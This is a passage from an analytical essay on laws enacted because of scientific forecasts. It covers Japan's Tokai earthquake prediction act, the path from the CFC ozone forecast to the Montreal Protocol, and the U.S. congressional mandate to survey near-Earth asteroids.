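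All of this depended on detecting "pre-slip", a slow movement that some seismologists expected on part of the fault shortly before the main rupture. In *Gap Between Research and Implementation*, Shozo Matsumura writes that the only field evidence for predicting a Tokai earthquake this way was a survey near Kakegawa, which recorded the ground tilting just before the 1944 earthquake. One seismologist argued in 2004 that the tilt could have been a surveying mistake. Others had calculated that about two meters of slip on a deeper part of the fault would explain the tilt. When Matsumura wrote in 2010, sensitive modern networks had still not detected pre-slip shortly before a big earthquake anywhere.

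### Mogi's gray warnings

Mogi, whose forecast had started this process, became one of the alarm's main critics. From 1987 he argued that the government should not force scientists to choose between "black" and "white". Clear warning signs had preceded very few past earthquakes. There was no reliable record of Tokai rupturing by itself, so nobody knew what signs to expect. Much of the fault also lay under the sea, where instruments were sparse. Because the only alarm available was an extreme one, he expected officials either to issue it on weak evidence or to hesitate until it was too late.

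He proposed adding a mild, or "gray", warning. Trains and cars would slow down while banks, hospitals and schools stayed open, and residents would secure their furniture and shut off the gas. This would cost little if the earthquake didn't come.

An example with invented numbers shows why a second warning level helps. Suppose a full shutdown costs 100 and prevents losses of 1,000 if the earthquake comes, while a mild warning costs 5 and prevents losses of 600. If officials can only order a shutdown or do nothing, a shutdown is worth ordering once the chance of an earthquake exceeds 10%. If they can also issue a mild warning, it is the best choice when the chance is between about 0.8% and 24%. Without the mild warning, officials do too little when the chance is between about 0.8% and 10% and too much when it is between 10% and about 24%, which are the two errors Mogi feared.

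He became chairman of the assessment committee in 1991 but couldn't persuade the agencies. They answered, according to a 1994 newspaper he quotes, that the administration should not act until it knew whether the situation was black or white. He resigned in March 1996 to draw public attention to the problem. In 2003 the government began revising its plans, and from 2004 the Meteorological Agency could issue an intermediate advisory before a full warning. Tomari, who covered the subject for years, says most of the press presented the new levels as a sign that prediction had improved, when they were actually introduced because doubt about prediction had grown.

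### Repeal or repair?

Robert Geller, another University of Tokyo seismologist, argued in a conference abstract, *いわゆる「東海地震」の長期的及び短期的予知に関する2つの課題* (Geller, 2014), that no one had stated the Tokai hypothesis in a testable form. He thought that about 40 years without the earthquake justified calling the hypothesis falsified and Tokai no more dangerous than similar regions. Since no one had found reliable warning signs either, he called on Japan to repeal the act and close the monitoring body.

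His second argument is stronger than his first. Matsumura gives the average interval between past Tokai earthquakes as 118.8 years. At that average rate, with no build-up of danger over time, the chance of 40 quiet years is about 71%, so the quiet is weak evidence about whether Tokai is dangerous. It is stronger evidence against the claim that the earthquake was imminent, because if the yearly chance had been 5% from the start, the probability of 40 quiet years would have been only 13%.

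Other warnings of the time did not do well either. In *夢から醒める時*, Manabu Hashimoto (2017) recalls checking, as a student in 1978, 19 places that the coordinating committee's reports had flagged since 1970, and finding that the expected earthquake had occurred in only one. That was a short time to judge the warnings, and most of them were vague.

Those who wanted to keep some form of the system had several replies. Matsumura argued that the government shouldn't redesign it whenever a new theory appeared, and that the region's behavior was unusual enough to justify close monitoring. By Tomari's account, officials reviewing the system in 2016 and 2017 worried about what would happen if only half of the Nankai Trough ruptured. They expected frightened residents to want instructions, and local leaders wanted the national government to issue them. Tomari answered that the Meteorological Agency could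 already publish information under other laws and mayors could already order evacuations.

He also thought the act had harmed seismology. He writes that scientists became reluctant to publish findings that questioned when or where the Tokai earthquake would occur, though nobody openly suppressed research. The government continued to fund prediction research, earmarking ¥78.6 billion for it between 1994 and 1998, and the Ministry of Finance tried and failed to end the program, as Daniel Aldrich mentions in his review of Smith's book *Predicting Disasters*.

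### What the money bought

The most useful results came from preparations that did not depend on a prediction. The Japan Times reports that Shizuoka spent ¥2.4 trillion from 1979 to 2017, or about ¥62 billion a year, on measures such as strengthening schools and hospitals, improving emergency transport and preventing mudslides. In fiscal 2017 a third of its residents took part in the annual earthquake drills, compared with 3.3% nationally. A companion law of 1980 raised the national government's share of the cost of many projects in the zone, for example from a third to a half for fire-fighting facilities. The Diet has extended this law nine times, most recently in 2025, and its project plans now run to fiscal 2029, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Special Fiscal Measures for Urgent Earthquake Countermeasures*.

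The ¥2.4 trillion total doesn't show how much Shizuoka would have spent without the forecast or how much damage the work would prevent. A Kyushu University project addressed the second question, and its results are in *Study on the economic impacts of the Tokai earthquake measures*, an entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research. The project estimated that the measures would reduce housing damage by ¥260 billion in Shizuoka and ¥18 billion in neighboring Yamanashi. It separately reported that the measures had no statistically detectable effect on the housing damage predicted for a Tokai earthquake.

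The summary does not reconcile these two results, and neither disproves the other. The yen figures are estimates that may be very imprecise, so the ¥260 billion is not a proven saving. The null result does not prove that the measures were useless, because the effect may be small or the data may be too weak to reveal it. Both results also concern housing, whereas much of the spending went on public buildings and roads, so subtracting one total from the other would not show whether the program was worthwhile.

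The forecast had far less influence on energy policy. Seven months after Mogi first presented it, a power company applied to build the Hamaoka nuclear plant near the center of the expected rupture, and the government approved the application before the end of 1970. Mogi worked on the Tokai problem for more than 30 years and says that neither the company nor the government ever asked him about the site.

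### Did the rest of Japan relax?

In January 1995 an earthquake in Kobe, well outside the Tokai zone, killed about 6,400 people. Critics partly blamed the act, because years of publicity had taught people to expect great earthquakes in Tokai and to expect scientists to announce them. Geller made the same complaint about the 2011 disaster in Tohoku, in northeastern Japan, where he thought complacency had worsened the damage.

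The best evidence that the promise of prediction weakened preparation comes from Shizuoka. According to Tomari, the prefecture's policy before the Kobe earthquake was to strengthen only half of its school buildings. Officials assumed that an alarm would empty the schools before the predicted earthquake, so they needed only enough surviving classrooms to teach in two shifts.

The critics have a weaker case that attention to Tokai held back preparation in the rest of the country. Takayoshi Iwata, a former Shizuoka official, told The Japan Times that every other prefecture ignored earthquake measures before 1995. But they might have done so without the Tokai forecast, and nobody has compared their efforts before and after 1976. The government also tightened the national building code in 1981 in response to the Miyagi earthquake, so attention to Tokai did not stop all progress elsewhere. Subsidies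 are better evidence for the critics. From 1980, the government subsidized school strengthening at higher rates in the Tokai zone, and the rest of Japan got nearly the same terms only in 1995, under a law the Diet passed unanimously after the Kobe earthquake.

### Giving up on certainty

In September 2017 a government working group concluded that scientists could not make the highly certain predictions that the alarm required, even for Tokai. Takane Hori, a contributor to the Seismological Society's collection, explains that observers had recorded hardly any cases worldwide of pre-slip in the last two or three days before a great earthquake. Hori adds that in computer simulations a fault could begin to slip faster and then slow down again without an earthquake, so even a clear signal from the strainmeters might not mean that one was coming.

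The Diet left the 1978 act in place, but the government stopped relying on the act's alarm, which no prime minister had ever used. Since November 2017 the Meteorological Agency has instead issued information about the whole Nankai Trough, reporting when the chance of a great earthquake is higher than usual. The government turned this into a permanent advisory system in 2019. The agency first used it in August 2024, which caused some public confusion, as Naoshi Hirata describes in *はじめて発表された南海トラフ地震臨時情報*. With an advisory, the government can urge people to prepare, or to leave the most exposed coasts, without shutting down the economy.

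The advisories depend partly on what has followed earlier earthquakes. The working group counted 96 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more worldwide since 1900, and 10 of them were followed within three days by a similar one in a neighboring area. Of 1,368 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, 24 (about 1.8%) were followed within a week by one at least as large in the same area. With the invented costs used above, a 1.8% chance would justify a mild warning but would be far too low to justify a shutdown.

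Tomari objects that these counts combine very different faults and include aftershocks, so they may not apply to the Nankai Trough. The trough's history offers little guidance on how long an advisory should last. Its two halves ruptured about 30 hours apart in 1854 but two years apart in 1944 and 1946, when a one-week advisory would have ended long before the second earthquake.

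## How much of the ozone treaty was owed to prediction, and how much to the ozone hole?

Unlike the Tokai earthquake, the ozone loss that two chemists forecast in 1974 has occurred, although the first severe loss appeared over Antarctica, where nobody had predicted it. By then the United States had banned most aerosol sprays that used the chemicals responsible, and Congress had passed a law about them based on the forecast alone. It is harder to tell whether the forecast or the Antarctic ozone hole led to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that began to limit the chemicals worldwide. Governments signed it more than two years after scientists reported the hole, but six months before an international review established what had caused it.

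### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A small amount of it in the stratosphere, about 12 to 30 miles up, absorbs most of the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are manufactured compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Because they are nontoxic, don't burn and hardly react with anything, companies used them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and plastic foam.

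In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, worked out where these gases go. Rain doesn't wash them out and nothing in the lower air breaks them down, so over decades they drift up into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms, which take part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in a two-step cycle. First, a chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule. Then a loose oxygen atom carries that one away, which leaves the chlorine free to destroy more ozone. The cycle stops for a while when the chlorine combines with hydrogen from methane, and it ends only when the chlorine sinks low enough for rain to remove it. Wilson and Vasich (2023), in *How UCI saved the ozone layer*, put the number of ozone molecules destroyed per chlorine atom at 100,000, while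 a Columbia University teaching slide gives about 10,000.

Molina and Rowland also calculated how much CFCs would build up in the atmosphere. At a constant rate of emission, the amount of a gas in the air rises until it equals one year's emissions multiplied by the average lifetime of a molecule in years. At the time, the atmosphere held about five years' worth of CFC production, and they estimated lifetimes of 40 to 150 years. Even if production didn't grow, the amount would rise to roughly 10 to 30 times that level.

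Their paper compared the chlorine that CFCs would eventually release with a similar quantity of nitrogen oxide from high-flying aircraft, which other researchers expected to destroy 6% of the ozone layer. It noted that the key reaction in the chlorine cycle was six times as fast, but gave no percentage of its own for the ozone loss. At a press conference, the two chemists warned that even a 10% loss could cause up to 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

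Nobody had measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs. Waiting until someone had was risky, because CFCs already in the lower atmosphere would keep rising and destroying ozone for decades after emissions stopped.

### Spray cans first

Congress held its first hearing on the subject in December 1974, six months after the paper appeared. In mid-1975 a White House task force called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended regulation if the National Academy of Sciences agreed (Pielke and Betsill, 1997, *Policy for science for policy*). The Academy agreed in its 1976 report, the first of three that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later cited in the Federal Register (1987) as warnings of substantial depletion.

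Consumers acted sooner. Nangle (1989) writes in *Stratospheric Ozone* that they turned away from aerosol sprays and flooded Congress with letters, and that Oregon banned sprays containing CFCs. CFC manufacturers responded with full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. But SC Johnson and a few other companies broke with the industry and advertised CFC-free products. According to Andersen and colleagues, almost every American company had switched before the federal ban of 1978.

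In June 1975 the Justice Department concluded that no agency could regulate aerosols for commercial, industrial or automotive use. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 provided that authority, and in May 1977 the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration proposed matching bans on nonessential sprays, which took effect in late 1978. Sprays had accounted for more than half of American CFC use in the early 1970s, and CFC use in sprays fell by about 95%. Canada, Norway and Sweden imposed similar bans, while the countries of the European Economic Community agreed only to a 30% cut.

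The American bans cost little because other propellants were cheaper. Refrigeration, foam-making and industrial cleaning had no easy replacement, and the EPA would need broader powers to deal with those uses.

### A law that did not require proof

Congress granted those powers in the Clean Air Act Amendments of August 1977. Section 157(b) of the amended act (*Public Law 95-95*, 1977) required the head of the EPA to propose regulations for any substance that "in his judgment may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", if the effect "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

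The EPA had two years to give Congress a final report. Its administrator then had to propose rules, taking account of cost and feasibility, and finalize them within three months. If he saw a danger before the report was done, he had to regulate promptly. Congress also ordered NASA and other agencies to monitor the stratosphere and report every two years, and told the president to seek international agreements.

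Under this wording, a reasonable expectation of harm was enough, and once the administrator held it, regulation became the default. Nobody had to show that the ozone layer had thinned, or that CFCs were certain to thin it. Nangle considers this an easier standard to meet than the "unreasonable risk" standard in the Toxic Substances Control Act. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, credits the language largely to Radford Byerly, a staff member of the House science committee. The phrase "in his judgment" was the wording's weak point, because an administrator who never formed the judgment arguably had no duty to regulate.

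This clause meets the four conditions for a warning-driven law, set out at the start, better than Japan's earthquake act does. Its findings cite the threat to ozone, it covers the chemicals in the forecast, and it followed the forecast by three years, with no measured loss or near miss in between. The vote is weaker evidence of political will. Members had considered almost the same language in 1975, in bills that failed because of unrelated provisions, and in 1977 they were voting on a long revision of the whole Clean Air Act.

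### The lull

In October 1980, a month before the presidential election, the EPA announced that it was considering an immediate freeze on the production of certain CFCs. Ronald Reagan won, and his first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, had little enthusiasm for further rules. In Congress, Representative Thomas Luken and Senator Lloyd Bentsen tried to remove the duty to regulate from the 1977 law. The Academy helped their case in 1982 by reporting that the threat seemed somewhat smaller than scientists had thought. Senator Robert Stafford led a successful effort to keep the duty in the law, but in 1983 the EPA told Congress that it had no immediate plans to regulate CFCs further.

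The estimates had changed because newer models could include several gases at once, and two that were also increasing, carbon dioxide and methane, could offset part of the loss from CFCs. World use of CFCs had also stopped growing, partly because of the aerosol bans and partly because of a recession. The review article *Learning about ozone depletion* uses the case to show how scientific learning can mislead policymakers when it combines limited observations with simplified models of a complex system. While the forecasts were becoming more reassuring, ozone over Antarctica was already falling. Andersen and colleagues report that research stations there recorded a drop of about 20% in 1981, but that none of the scientists published the figures at the time or compared them with those from other stations.

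The 1977 clause therefore produced no rules for refrigeration, foam or solvents during these years. World CFC production grew again by about 5% a year from 1983, and by 1986 output of the two main CFCs was nearly back to its 1974 peak. But the clause was still law, so a court could enforce it.

### The order of events

Short accounts of the treaty, such as Wilson and Vasich's, tend to go straight from the discovery of the hole to the signing in Montreal. The fuller sequence below draws on the EPA's 1987 notice, Andersen and colleagues' timeline, and State Department legal memos in Colson and Kennedy (1987), *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions on the Regulation*.

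| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 27, 1984 | The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sues the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs under the 1977 clause |
| March 1985 | Governments agree on the Vienna Convention, which provides for joint research but sets no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | British scientists report that springtime ozone over Antarctica has fallen by about 40% |
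| December 1985 | The EPA and the NRDC agree on a settlement |
| May 17, 1986 | A federal judge approves it and sets deadlines for the EPA to decide whether to regulate |
| December 1, 1986 | Treaty negotiations resume |
| September 16, 1987 | Twenty-four countries sign the Montreal Protocol |
| December 1987 | The EPA proposes rules to carry out the protocol, meeting the court's extended deadline |
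| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel, an international scientific review, concludes that CFCs and related chemicals caused the hole |

In its 1980 notice, the EPA had called CFC emissions a significant and increasing threat to health and the environment. The NRDC argued that this statement amounted to the judgment the 1977 clause required, and that the agency therefore had to regulate.

In the lawsuit, the court only ordered the EPA to make a decision by a certain date, and the agency could still decide against regulation. But on June 4, 1987, Colson and Kennedy advised that a decision not to regulate would probably not survive in court, given what was already on the record about the risk.

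### Did the hole produce the treaty?

The main evidence for the hole's influence is how much changed after scientists reported it. At Vienna in March 1985, governments could not even agree to ban nonessential aerosols. Thirty months later they agreed to halve CFC production and consumption. Goodman and Bogart write in *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol* that the discovery prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its discussions with industry and other countries. Joseph Farman, who led the British team, told reporters confidently that CFCs were to blame, although he had no proof. In October 1986 an American expedition found 20 to 50 times as much chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) over Antarctica as elsewhere in the atmosphere, which strongly suggested that chlorine was involved.

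Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, gave a different account in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005). He told a Senate committee that the arguments for controls had rested on unproven theories, and that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly that might have natural causes. Benedick had some reason to present his treaty as a work of foresight, but the EPA's notice of December 1987 supports his account. The agency wrote that it had "de facto assumed" that the hole was unrelated to CFCs. It also set aside preliminary reports of a global decline because scientists were still checking them, and relied on an assessment that had found no statistically significant change in total ozone.

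The EPA justified the American rules with a forecast. In its middle scenario, with CFC use growing by about 2.7% a year and no new limits, the ozone layer would lose 3.9% by 2025 and 39.9% by 2075. Among Americans then alive or born by 2075, the agency expected this to cause about 3 million additional deaths from the common, usually curable skin cancers, with a range of 1.5 million to 4.5 million, and 187,000 from melanoma. The ozone loss by 2075 would be 7% if CFC use grew by 1.2% a year, and more than 50% if it grew by 3.8%. Because an agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to leave out disputed evidence, the EPA's notice shows the legal basis for the rules but not everything that influenced the negotiators.

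The terms of the treaty also suited the gradual loss that had been forecast better than they suited the hole. By Molina and Rowland's arithmetic, halving emissions would halve the eventual build-up, so the two main CFCs would still reach roughly 5 to 15 times their early-1970s level. That would have slowed a gradual loss but not closed the hole, since later studies found that the Antarctic loss would be permanent even if chlorine and bromine stayed at their existing levels. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the terms were a compromise. The United States had asked for cuts of up to 95%, and the European Community was the main opponent.

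Public alarm doesn't seem to have been decisive either, at least in the United States. Pielke reports that in a poll taken three or four months after the signing, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about it. If the hole influenced the treaty, it may have done so mostly through officials and scientists.

### The lawsuit and the White House

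Pielke and Betsill argue that the 1977 clause, and the lawsuit that enforced it, brought the United States back into the negotiations. The political scientist W. Henry Lambright had credited NASA's management of the research and the influence of other countries' concern. Pielke and Betsill reply that other countries had been concerned for years without drawing the United States in.

The ozone hole can't explain why the EPA was in court, because the NRDC sued six months before the British paper appeared. The suit relied on a 1977 law and a 1980 notice, both based on the forecast. But the settlement came seven months after the paper, so the hole may have made the agency more willing to settle. The lawsuit explains only the American position, and the court had no power to require a treaty. In July 1986 a State Department lawyer wrote that the domestic and international efforts could proceed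 independently, though it would make sense for them to come together at some point.

The American position was still in doubt as the deadline approached. A cabinet-level meeting in May 1987 had failed to settle the deep divisions between agencies that Benedick (1987) described in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), Secretary of State George Shultz blocked efforts by the Interior Department, the trade representative and the budget office to weaken the treaty, and Reagan overruled the opposition in his cabinet.

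One objection, in a White House file at the Reagan Library (2024), was that the United States had acted alone in the 1970s and CFC emissions had not fallen. This was only partly right, because world production of the two main CFCs declined between 1976 and 1984 as companies used less in aerosols, but growth in other uses then canceled this decline. The history could equally support the EPA's conclusion that controls had to be international and cover more than spray cans.

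### Substitutes and the companies that sold them

Another explanation is that American industry accepted the treaty because it stood to profit. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1980 it patented a way to make HFC-134a, which became the leading chemical substitute, and it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the signing. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA in 1987, told TIME that Reagan was supportive, especially once it became clear that business was too and that there was a market for alternatives.

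The 1980 patent also shows the limits of this explanation, because the lull followed it. In 1987 a team of experts working for the EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, so DuPont could expect a large market for them only if governments restricted CFCs. Pielke quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared the problem to the chicken and the egg because substitutes depended on regulation, which in turn depended on the promise of substitutes.

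The court deadline probably made a treaty more attractive to American companies. If the EPA was likely to regulate them anyway, they were better off if their European competitors faced the same limits. The EPA also preferred joint action, because other countries might decide they didn't need to join if it imposed limits on its own, Thomas said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The agency made its rules conditional on the treaty's ratification.

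Substitutes like DuPont's were a smaller part of the solution than this account suggests. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals switched to other fluorinated chemicals such as HFC-134a. The rest were handled with different technologies, with equipment that leaked less, or by doing without.

Other explanations emphasize people more than evidence or profits. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, mainly credits scientists who campaigned and their allies across borders. A 2018 talk announced by the Institute for Science and Society (2018) rejected the assumption that science drives policymaking at all, noting that ozone science developed late while protection came swiftly. The aerosol bans did come swiftly, but the treaty came 13 years after the forecast. Individual scientists clearly mattered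 in the 1970s, when Rowland and Molina called for a boycott and people stopped buying sprays. But scientists were also warning about CFCs during the lull, so campaigning alone can't explain why controls became possible in 1987.

The treaty fits best with laws that followed both a forecast and a near miss. The forecast led to the American law, the lawsuit and the official case for controls. The ozone hole had done little or no harm to the negotiators, but it may well have helped turn an agreement to do research into an agreement to cut production. However, the court deadline, renewed growth in CFC use and industry's change of mind came in the same two and a half years, so we can't separate their effects from the hole's by timing.

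### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

The first limits were modest. The schedule in the EPA's notice would hold CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Halons, related chemicals that contain bromine and are used in fire extinguishers, would stay at 1986 levels from about 1992.

The negotiators had expected the science to change, so they required expert assessments from 1989 and at least every four years after that. The parties, meaning the countries that have joined the treaty, can respond in two ways:

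- An adjustment speeds up the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The parties try to reach consensus, but can vote by a two-thirds majority as a last resort, with extra conditions to protect large groups of countries. The decision then binds every party, normally after six months, without another round of ratification.
- An amendment usually adds new chemicals, and it binds only the countries that ratify it.

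The adjustment procedure removes many of the stages at which a warning can fail to lead to action. A legislature that has ratified the protocol doesn't have to vote again before its country accepts an earlier deadline, although officials may still need to change domestic rules.

The parties soon used both methods. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by small but significant amounts since 1969. Benedick explains that this mattered for policy because depletion was no longer only a theory and the models behind the treaty had probably underestimated it. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, with a few exemptions. In 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to January 1996 and set one of January 1994 for halons. Developing countries had until 2010 for both, and a fund created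 in 1990 helped pay for their transition. By 2016 the parties had adopted six sets of adjustments and five amendments.

These faster deadlines are much weaker evidence that prediction can lead to laws than the 1977 clause is, because they came after damage had been measured. Congress kept the principle of acting before proof when it re-enacted the clause in 1990. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of Administrator*, still requires the EPA to regulate promptly when its head reasonably anticipates harm.

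Andersen and colleagues report that countries had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls by 2017. In January 2023 a United Nations-backed panel said it expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the treaty.

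## Why did Congress order an asteroid search, and why did it miss its deadline?

In December 2005 Congress told NASA to find, within 15 years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids and comets at least 140 meters across. Nobody knew of an object on course to hit the Earth, and no impact in recorded history is known to have killed many people. Congress was acting before the harm occurred, as it had with the ozone clause of 1977. But the asteroid law only set a goal, with no money to reach it, whereas the ozone clause gave an agency a duty that a court could enforce. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45% of these objects.

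### A hazard with almost no victims

Most of the evidence for the danger is geological. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and two chemists reported that a thin layer of clay from the time of the dinosaurs' extinction contained far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust but common in meteorites, so they proposed that a huge asteroid had caused the extinction. Geologists later identified a buried crater of the right age on Mexico's Yucatan Peninsula.

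The impacts of the last century or so were tiny by comparison. In 1908 an object 50 to 100 meters across exploded over Tunguska, a remote part of Siberia, and flattened about 2,000 square kilometers of forest, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2007). In 2013 an 18-meter object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, breaking windows and injuring more than 1,000 people, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

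In March 1989 an asteroid about a third of a mile wide passed within 430,000 miles of Earth, less than twice the distance to the Moon. Astronomers noticed it only after its closest approach. The following year, NASA's authorization act directed the agency to hold two workshops, one on detecting such objects and one on intercepting them.

### Requests, a comet and a small budget

The detection workshop met in 1991. Its report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, came out in 1992 and recommended an international network of telescopes to search for objects more than a kilometer wide. In 1993, the House science committee held a hearing on the results of both workshops.

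In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter, as astronomers had predicted, and left dark marks that amateurs could see through small telescopes. That year the House committee asked NASA to work with the Defense Department and other countries to catalog the objects larger than a kilometer that cross Earth's orbit, and to do so within a decade.

The comet probably made the request easier to support, but it can't explain why Congress took up the subject, since the workshops and the hearing had already taken place. Later records also rarely mention the comet. The background paper for a 2002 hearing, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003), has only one sentence about it.

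The 1994 request appeared in a committee report, which guides an agency but is not legally binding. In 1995 a working group under Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, proposed finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometer within 10 years. NASA did not adopt this target, known as the Spaceguard goal, until 1998, when it set a deadline of 2008.

That June, the planetary scientist Clark Chapman told a House subcommittee that the survey would need upgrades at four existing sites, plus either a new two-meter telescope or about six of the Air Force's one-meter telescopes (*Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, Chapman, 1998). NASA's plan mainly covered the upgrades, and the agency refused to build new telescopes. Chapman asked Congress to give the survey its own budget line, with money that did not come out of existing research.

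Congress provided $3.5 million for the survey in each of fiscal years 2001 and 2002. Two of the main search projects used Air Force telescopes. By the end of 2006 the survey had found 701 of an estimated 1,100 large objects, or 64%. NASA announced in 2011 that the share found had passed 90%, about three years late.

### Why one kilometer?

The size limit in the Spaceguard goal reflects how often objects of each size strike and how much harm they do. In 2007, the House Committee on Science and Technology gave the following intervals between strikes, mostly from NASA, and cautioned that the literature was not entirely consistent. The energy column assumes that all objects have the same speed and density, so energy rises with the cube of the diameter.

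| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Energy compared with a 50-meter object | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 meters | 100 to 500 years | 1 | Local disaster |
| Over 1 kilometer | A few hundred thousand to 1 million years | 8,000 | Global disaster |
| Over 10 kilometers | 50 to 100 million years | 8 million | Mass extinction |

An asteroid about a kilometer wide or larger would cause global harm. Debris from the impact would spread through the whole atmosphere and block some sunlight, so crops could fail in countries far away. Asteroids of this size are also easier to search for than smaller ones, because they are brighter and there are far fewer of them.

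Suppose that such an object strikes once every 500,000 years and kills 1.5 billion people. The interval is within the range above, but the death toll is invented. The expected-loss calculation used earlier for money then gives 3,000 deaths a year. Now suppose that a survey finds 90% of these objects and astronomers calculate that none of them will hit the Earth in the next century. Expected deaths for that century fall to 300 a year, all from the undiscovered 10%. That is a reduction of 2,700 a year, or 270,000 over the century. Ten years of searching at $3.5 million a year costs $35 million, or about $130 for each expected death removed.

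That price depends on deflection, because the survey saves lives only if it finds an asteroid on a collision course, which has about one chance in 5,600 over the century, and somebody then deflects it. If every orbit turns out to be safe, the survey will have saved nobody and only shown that the danger was smaller than people had reason to fear. Counting this way before the search begins also gives 270,000 expected lives saved, provided that deflection always works. If deflection worked only half the time and the death toll were a tenth as large, the search would still cost only about $2,600 per expected life saved, plus the small expected cost of a deflection mission.

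Once astronomers had found most of the large objects, much more of the remaining danger came from smaller ones. In 2003 a NASA study team recommended extending the search to objects as small as 140 meters, the size Congress later chose. That made the task much bigger, since about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids are above that size, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*.

### Enthusiasts and rivals

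The search had committed supporters in both parties. George Brown, a California Democrat, chaired the House science committee in 1993 and 1994. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, chaired its space subcommittee by 1998 and later sponsored the bill that named the survey after Brown. Rohrabacher opened the 2002 hearing, held while Congress was debating war with Iraq, by saying that some objects in space could make Saddam Hussein look benign.

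No industry stood to lose from a catalog of asteroids, whereas the makers of CFCs had fought the ozone forecast for years. Chapman's plea for a separate budget line suggests that the survey competed with other NASA programs for money.

In 2002 the House Committee on Science attributed the growing public attention partly to several close encounters with asteroids that the survey had discovered. One of them, a few hundred meters wide, had passed 510,000 miles away in January, a month after its discovery. Each improvement in telescopes reveals more close passes, so reminders of the asteroid hazard depend less on luck than reminders of other hazards do.

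The low cost of the first step seems to have been the most important of these advantages. After 2005, the search still had supporters in Congress and no organized opponents, and asteroids still passed close to Earth, but the search needed a much larger budget, which it did not get for years.

### The 2005 act

The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, reproduced in the US Code's *Near-Earth Objects* (2018), opens by citing the extinction of the dinosaurs and calls near-Earth objects "a serious and credible threat to humankind." It adds that astronomers had discovered several of them only within days of their closest approach to Earth. The Act required NASA to carry out a survey and set a goal of 90% completion within 15 years. It also gave NASA one year to send Congress a recommended method and a proposed budget.

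The act easily meets three of the four conditions for a warning-driven law. It cites the forecast, it orders a search for the objects described there, and no comparable disaster had struck Americans. The fourth condition, timing, is harder to judge. The impact theory was 25 years old by then, so it can't explain why Congress acted in 2005. A year earlier, astronomers had discovered Apophis, an asteroid about 300 meters wide, and for a few days they calculated a chance of more than 2% that it would hit the Earth in 2029. That may have helped prompt the act, but close passes are so common that almost any asteroid law would follow one. The NASA Office of Inspector General reports that astronomers expected up to 53 objects, many of them very small, to pass closer than the Moon in 2025 alone.

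NASA sent its report in March 2007 without recommending a method or including a budget. It offered to use other agencies' telescopes where it could, but said that "due to current budget constraints, NASA cannot initiate a new program at this time." It planned to spend $4.1 million a year through 2012, slightly more than it had spent on the easier search.

### Fifteen years without the telescope

NASA knew how the survey could meet the deadline. In a 2007 report, it estimated that it would find 83% of the potentially hazardous objects by 2020 if it shared two observatories that other agencies were planning, and that adding a dedicated telescope, in service by 2015, would bring the total to 90%. One of the shared observatories was the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, whose managers estimated that a 12-year asteroid survey would cost about $125 million.

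The dedicated telescope was not built, and the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, now the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, was still preparing to start its survey in 2025. NASA's own asteroid budget explains only part of the delay, because the plan also relied on projects that other agencies had not yet approved.

The NASA Office of Inspector General estimates that 24% of the target asteroids had been found by September 2014 and about 45% by April 2025. If the share rose steadily between those dates, it was about 37% at the December 2020 deadline. At that pace, the survey would reach 90% around 2048, but it will probably take longer because the brightest objects tend to be found first.

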